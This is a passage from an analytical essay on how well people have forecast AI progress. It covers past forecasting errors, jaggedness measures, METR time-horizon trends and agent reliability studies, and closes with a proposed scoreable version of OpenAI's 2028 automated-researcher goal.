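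The panel's question is still open, because the prize institute recognises a solution only after publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, whose own estimate was 40%, suggested that these rules might explain the lower estimates. They probably explain some of the gap, but a solution published as late as 2028 could still have met the deadline, so most of the panel must also have doubted that AI could produce one.

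### Do experts forecast better?

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts predict the arrival of human-level AI no differently from non-experts. About a third of each group expected it 16 to 25 years after the date of their forecast, and 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts made similar predictions rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether the person was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation. Among predictions from researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% were for 10 to 25 years, compared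 with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. The groups no longer look alike, although the differences are uncertain because there are so few predictions.

The finding about distance has held up better. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other problems from the same data, which left 65 predictions. Predictions made before 2000 and those made after it placed human-level AI about equally far ahead. If people had been estimating a fixed date, the later predictions should have placed it closer. The speech specialists who kept answering "in ten years" did much the same.

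The predicted wait has shortened recently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys of researchers, one from 2016 with a median date of 2061 and one from 2023 with a median of 2047. The paper leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress or returning to their old habit. The new date was 24 years away, which is suspiciously close to the usual range. But the predicted wait fell by 21 years in about seven, so many researchers must have changed their minds.

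Experts tend to do well at tasks with quick feedback, but someone who predicts AI in 20 years gets no feedback for most of a career. Short-term forecasts are easier to check. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have answers so far, which include some on climate and weapons. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that extended existing trends.

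### How recent forecasters scored themselves

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
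| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents predicted benchmark results well overall. Their forecasts were too low for revenue and too high for public concern. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculated that a correct one would have raised even a fairly bold forecast to only about $19 billion.

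In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, reviewed her answers. She had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and had forecast revenue of about $17 billion. This surprised her, because people usually say forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical use.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, overestimated the pace of progress on most measures. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July Lifland and Kokotajlo updated this estimate to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than the scenario's forecast. The scenario also correctly predicted that AI agents would be impressive in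 demonstrations, unreliable in practice and slow to gain widespread use.

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, while several in 2024 and 2025 slightly overestimated it. Applying the same correction to every forecast would therefore have made some of them worse. Enthusiasm for technology in general doesn't explain the misses, since the tournament's participants greatly overestimated progress on capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

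These reviews provide little evidence about brittleness. A rise from 72% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show whether the remaining failures are on harder problems or on slightly unfamiliar ones.

### Which errors survive the selection?

People remember spectacular failures, so a history of forecasts will contain too many of them. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, avoids this by grading all its own predictions. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Its editors choose and grade the predictions themselves, and predicting a year ahead is easier than predicting a decade ahead, but the record is still much better than Cyc's.

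People who volunteer forecasts in public also differ from those who answer surveys. AI Impacts estimated that public statements put human-level AI about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did, though the comparison rests on small groups. Some statements were hardly forecasts. Lenat gave the date "September 1, 1994" as a joke, and Musk chose the figure of ten billion miles while dismissing a competitor.

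Graders also have a lot of freedom in how they score forecasts. The 20% threshold for Suleyman's "largely eliminated" was set after he made the forecast. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong describes having to decide whether "within thirty years" is a range or an end date. He also included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer believed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027, and lists four as open or too early to judge.

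Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases either. Eight of the forecasts in the table of verdicts came from one project, Cyc, and depended on the same few assumptions. If the reading program didn't work, several of them had to fail together.

The clearest errors are those a reader can find in the reasoning without knowing how the forecasts turned out. A threshold with no measured curve behind it was a guess when it was announced. Counting miles did not measure safety, and a 99% average did not establish that a system could do a hundred things in a row. The assumption that new cases run out is clearly an error only for open-ended jobs such as driving, and anyone can test it with a log of cases that have occurred only once. Judging by known failures is a sampling mistake, whoever does it.

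Two errors, choosing the wrong method and mistaking a present failure for a permanent limit, are harder to establish because they usually become visible only in hindsight. Few people remember a sceptic who correctly predicted that a now-forgotten program would never work. But the 2022 tournament set its questions in advance, and its forecasters gave low probabilities to what AI then achieved. This is good evidence that people underestimated AI over those three years, though only on abilities that already had tests.

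## What is now expected of scale, and do the old errors apply?

Nearly everyone who forecasts AI now expects it to keep improving, but they disagree about whether its weak abilities will catch up with its strong ones. Some think larger models and broader training will close the gap within a few years. Others expect AI to keep making elementary mistakes long after it has overtaken the best mathematicians. Checking either forecast requires a way to measure how uneven AI's abilities are.

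### How uneven is a model?

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compare a model with people on each of several tasks. They subtract the average human score from the model's score, then divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people differ. The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats the average person. They limit *z* to 3 in either direction, so that one freakish skill can't dominate. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these results over all *N* tasks:

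*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

where *z̄* is their average. A model that is equally far above people at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is equally far below them.

Their worked example uses two tests, the AIME (an American school mathematics competition with 15 questions) and the first version of Chollet's ARC puzzles:

| | Average person | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
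|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME, *z* | 0 | 1 | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| ARC, *z* | 0 | 1 | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

By this measure Gemini became much smoother, because it improved far more at the puzzles than at mathematics. But its mathematics score had almost no room to rise. A perfect 15 on the AIME gives a *z* of 2.50, and no system can score higher, however good it is at mathematics. A model's best abilities usually reach the top of a test first, so an index built from such tests will tend to fall as models improve, even if the real gaps are growing. The example also compares the model with good young mathematicians on one test and with a broader group of people on the other. Morris and colleagues offer it only as an illustration of the method.

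By contrast, *AI in 2025* (2025), a review of the year's progress, calculated that models' scores across a set of separate ability scales had become more uneven. The standard deviation of each model's scores rose from 0.50 for GPT-3 to 0.83 for GPT-4 and o1, and 0.89 for o3. About 11% of o3's abilities were also weaker than its predecessor's, which had not happened with the earlier models. The series ends in 2025.

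Both calculations assume that a step on one scale is as large as a step on another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. This is a bigger problem for an index of unevenness than for a ranking, because the index depends on the distances between scores.

"Evening out" can also mean either that the gaps between an AI's abilities shrink or that even its weakest abilities rise above the human level. A model with *z*-scores of 0.1 and 3 has an index of 1.45, while one with −0.5 and 0.5 has an index of only 0.5. The first model is more jagged, but it beats the average person at both tasks. Most people who expect jaggedness to stop mattering seem to expect AI's weakest abilities to rise above the human level, whatever happens to the gaps.

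Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, points out that AI progress looks slower to people who judge it by its worst performance than to people who judge it by its best. Coey also warns against waiting for the worst performance to catch up, because by then the average and the best will be far beyond human level.

### Four expectations

Anthropic's forecast of broad ability is already coming due. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained part of the reasoning in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that early language models learned from a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, and that they began to generalise once developers trained them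 on much of the web. He expected the same to happen as developers broaden the range of tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

Two founders of DeepMind also think human-level breadth is near. Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (October 2026). In December 2025 he had said that scaling would be at least a key component, but that one or two further breakthroughs would probably be needed. Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, so his forecast is about AI's weakest abilities. His date has barely moved since 2011, when his average estimate was 2028. That is unusual, because most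 forecasters of human-level AI have moved their dates back as time passed, but his date could still be wrong.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He thought that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. Patel agrees. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he observes that companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close.

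To illustrate the problem, Patel describes a biologist who had been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a network for that. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a job contains a hundred such small tasks, which change from day to day. A worker is valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

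This is a good account of what current models lack, but the dilemma is too simple. Training on many particular skills could teach a model the general skill of learning new ones, much as predicting many particular sentences taught models everyday facts. A commenter on Patel's essay made roughly this point. Companies also have a reason to teach a model Excel now, because customers will pay for it.

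Patel expects human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. He thinks AI companies will earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, doubts that the unevenness will go away soon. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, gives four reasons:

- **Checking.** Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Nobody has a good automatic check for a business strategy, or for a plan that gets three children into suitable summer camps.
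- **Context.** A model can read a whole program as text. It can't as easily read what Toner's colleague has learned about managing university grants, such as which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception.
- **Opponents.** A scientist's AI assistant works among people who want it to succeed. A military system faces people trying to make it fail.
- **Physical work.** Some laboratories suit robots, while others depend on someone who knows where to tape a takeaway container to the apparatus.

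More computation would not affect all four in the same way. A larger model might well judge a strategy better, but it still wouldn't have facts that only a colleague knows unless someone gave it access to that colleague. Toner grants that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, so her forecast is about the order and timing of the gains.

Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the image of a jagged frontier, thinks small gaps can block a whole job. *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, gives his example of a team that used GPT-4.1 to redo 12 medical reviews in two days, which would have taken people about 12 work-years. The model was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't email researchers for unpublished data. That gap caused less than 1% of the errors, but it meant the team still needed an expert. Mollick also expects such gaps to close suddenly. Once Google's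 image generator could draw legible text, AI systems became able to make good slides almost overnight.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect rapid progress to continue, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

### Thirty-two open problems

Mathematics provides the best evidence of how capable AI has become where it is strongest. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. AI did more than search for counterexamples,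 which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model can only repeat what its training data covers, since the data contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A year earlier, *AI in 2025* had described AI's contributions to mathematics as new implications of existing facts and techniques. It conceded that most human mathematics probably fits that description too.

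They are much weaker evidence that abilities are evening out, because answers are easiest to check in mathematics. Coey notes that best-case performance is what matters when one success is enough. If an AI system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem at each attempt, it has a 99% chance of at least one proof in 500 independent attempts, and the checker rejects the failed ones. The same 1% success rate would be useless in a self-driving car, because failed journeys can't be discarded.

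Mathematical errors get through without a computer check. OpenAI published a collection of results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

### METR's two task lengths

METR's measurements, which rate tasks by how long they take people, come closer to ordinary work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The headline figure is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that the 80% figure is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

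The two figures have grown at different rates. The GPT-5 figures below come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the others are METR's estimates as of February 2026:

| Model | Released | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

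Between the last two models, the length of tasks that models complete 50% of the time grew more than sixfold, while the length they complete 80% of the time grew by about two and a half times. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* found this odd because the two had previously moved together. One possible explanation is that models are improving faster at completing longer tasks some of the time than at completing shorter ones reliably.

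But the widening gap could also come from the test. METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 50% length for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Extending the fitted curves to 99% success gives task lengths of about half a minute for GPT-5 and only nine seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. Since the newer model is unlikely to be worse at very short tasks, a few noisy results on long tasks have probably flattened its curve, so the curve shouldn't be used to predict high reliability.

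The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single model's figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change a model's task length by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

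People who trusted the trend have still done better than people who expected it to slow down. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, already above the long-run trend, and by March she thought this was much too low. By then METR was running out of hard enough tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded task set as nearly saturated, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours on that set unreliable.

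In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, which also bear on the split between checkable and open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and philosophical arguments are hard to judge objectively, but Toner's first reason predicts this pattern.

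### What happens on real work

Companies have begun to publish success rates for tasks that their own staff hand to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, is the most detailed. The Rundown AI gives its estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
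| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast progress, with proportionally larger gains on the longer tasks. Some of the progress may be due to the researchers, who chose what to delegate and probably got better at choosing.

Task length explains only part of the remaining failures. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of human time, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply about 21% on six-hour tasks, well below the 35% that OpenAI estimated. The kind of task seems to matter as well. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Checking training runs and coding this software are both part of the same company's research, so an agent's performance can be uneven even within what looks from outside like one job.

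Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He converted scores on other benchmarks to estimate that the best model in early September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. This was 133 times the length he estimated for tasks inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length for Google (about 9 minutes). When he compared the same models in both settings, the ratios were still 33 and 41.

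A gap that large is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, but the 80% standard exaggerates it. Some real requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out. If 15% are, even a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time, and a very good one might reach 80% only on trivial tasks. Naam's benchmark figure is also a conversion, and it lies in the range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable.

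A small test by the research organisation Epoch AI avoids some of these problems, because Epoch knew exactly what it wanted done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI ability. The standard for an employee of a specialised research group is much higher than that for the average person, so this result doesn't refute a forecast like Legg's, but it does show that leading the benchmarks is not yet enough to do that job.

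### Does reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures accuracy, but also whether agents repeat their results, cope with changed conditions and can tell when they are likely to be wrong. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general office-style tasks and simulated airline customer service, running each task five times.

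One of their measures shows how this differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails at the others scores 1, while an agent that has an 80% chance at every task has the same accuracy but scores 0.36.

Over those two years, the models' accuracy rose a lot and their overall reliability only a little. It improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks, which are less structured. The details are more mixed:

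- Agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. The newest models were modestly better at this.
- Newer models' stated confidence matched their average accuracy more closely. On the general tasks, however, they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.
- The newest models broke rules much less often in customer service. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

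The second finding shows why an average can mislead. A model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from those scores which fifth of the answers is wrong.

The overall score probably understates the progress. It excludes rule-breaking, where some of the gains were clearest, because the researchers didn't want a good average to hide a rare disaster. Agents also lose points for reaching the right result by a different route each time, which matters to an auditor but not to most customers. The tests covered only two sets of tasks, one with just 26 items. So reliability has probably lagged behind accuracy, but how far depends a good deal on how reliability is defined.

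The same paper suggests that the lag matters more when nobody checks an agent's work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant if a person reviews what it does, but unacceptable otherwise. This helps explain why programmers adopted AI so quickly while other jobs have changed less.

### The argument from history

Someone who has followed these forecasts since Cyc might argue as follows:

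1. Earlier attempts to cure brittleness by covering more cases fell short.
2. Scaling is another attempt to cover more cases.
3. So scaling will fall short too.

The first premise is true if "fell short" means that the promised result did not arrive on time, but not if it means that coverage achieved little, as speech recognisers and language models show. There are also too few cases to support a firm generalisation. Even if we count Cyc, n-grams, scan-reading, supervised driving and text prediction as five independent failures, a standard rule for small samples (add one success and one failure to the record) gives the next attempt a one in seven chance of success. The cases are also not independent, and not all of them are clear failures.

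The second premise is about half right. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares current training to "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Companies now pay experts for worked examples of their reasoning, where they once paid for rules. *AI in 2025* similarly concluded that models had improved mostly at what developers had trained them to do. If so, developers are adding skills one at a time, as Lenat's staff did with facts.

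But scaling has advantages that Cyc lacked. Adding a fact about bread to Cyc helped only with questions about bread, whereas training a language model on more text improved it at many unrelated tasks. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for working through problems. A model trained this way can solve problems it has never encountered, as the mathematical results show.

Unlike Cyc, scaling also has measured curves, though they don't cover everything its supporters expect. The curves for text prediction held over a huge range. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel complains that people use the prestige of those curves to support claims about reinforcement learning, which has no well-fitted public trend. He cites Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much computation to give a boost like that from one GPT model to the next.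 METR's trend partly addresses this complaint because it tracks completed tasks, whatever produced the improvement. But most of METR's evidence is about software tasks that a program can mark.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the causes of the earlier failures still applied. Some of them apply less now, because current models can work out many new cases and use the facts they have far better than models did in 2022.

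People still make one old mistake, which is to infer from high scores on familiar, checkable tasks that a system will be dependable on unfamiliar ones. The results from OpenAI, Epoch AI and Princeton all suggest that this inference is unsafe. The history is therefore a good reason to distrust dates for dependable AI that people extrapolate from benchmark curves. But machines can become dependable even if people predicted it for bad reasons, so the failed forecasts are weak evidence that they never will.

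Optimists also argue from history, and their argument has the same flaw. They say that AI has repeatedly done particular things sceptics said it never would, so it will also overcome its present unevenness. But LeCun's forecast about the table failed because models could learn the fact indirectly from text, which is little evidence about whether they can manage a university's grants. Optimists would still have to show that Toner's reasons are wrong.

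### A forecast that could be scored

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A month later, OpenAI estimated that its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. Both statements can be true, because "can carry out" doesn't specify how often they succeed and "under human direction" allows for help. If the company judges the 2028 goal in the same way, it may be able to declare success regardless of the results.

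A version that outsiders could score would fill in the four parts of a forecast:

- **Input.** Before the test, OpenAI publishes how much computation it used for training and which kinds of research task it included.
- **Mechanism.** Training on many kinds of task improves performance on other kinds. To test this, OpenAI leaves two of ten kinds of research work out of the system's task training.
- **Outcome.** The system attempts 1,000 tasks, 100 of each kind, drawn at random from work that researchers recently completed and that took them two to five days. Without help, it succeeds at 80% overall and at no less than 60% of any kind, including choosing which experiment to run next. Its success rate on the two omitted kinds is at most ten points below its average on the rest. Outside researchers grade its work mixed in with people's, without knowing which is which.
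- **Date.** 31 March 2028.

The numbers are a matter of judgement, and OpenAI might reasonably prefer others. A hundred tasks of each kind would measure a 60% success rate to within about ten points, which is enough to expose a serious weakness. Using completed work saves labour, since new tasks of this length would take one person well over ten years.

Because the conditions are separate, a partial success would also be informative. A system that reached 80% overall but only 20% at choosing experiments would be a research assistant with uneven abilities. If it did well on the eight kinds it had been trained on but badly on the other two, OpenAI would have extended its coverage, and Patel would have been right about how the models learn.
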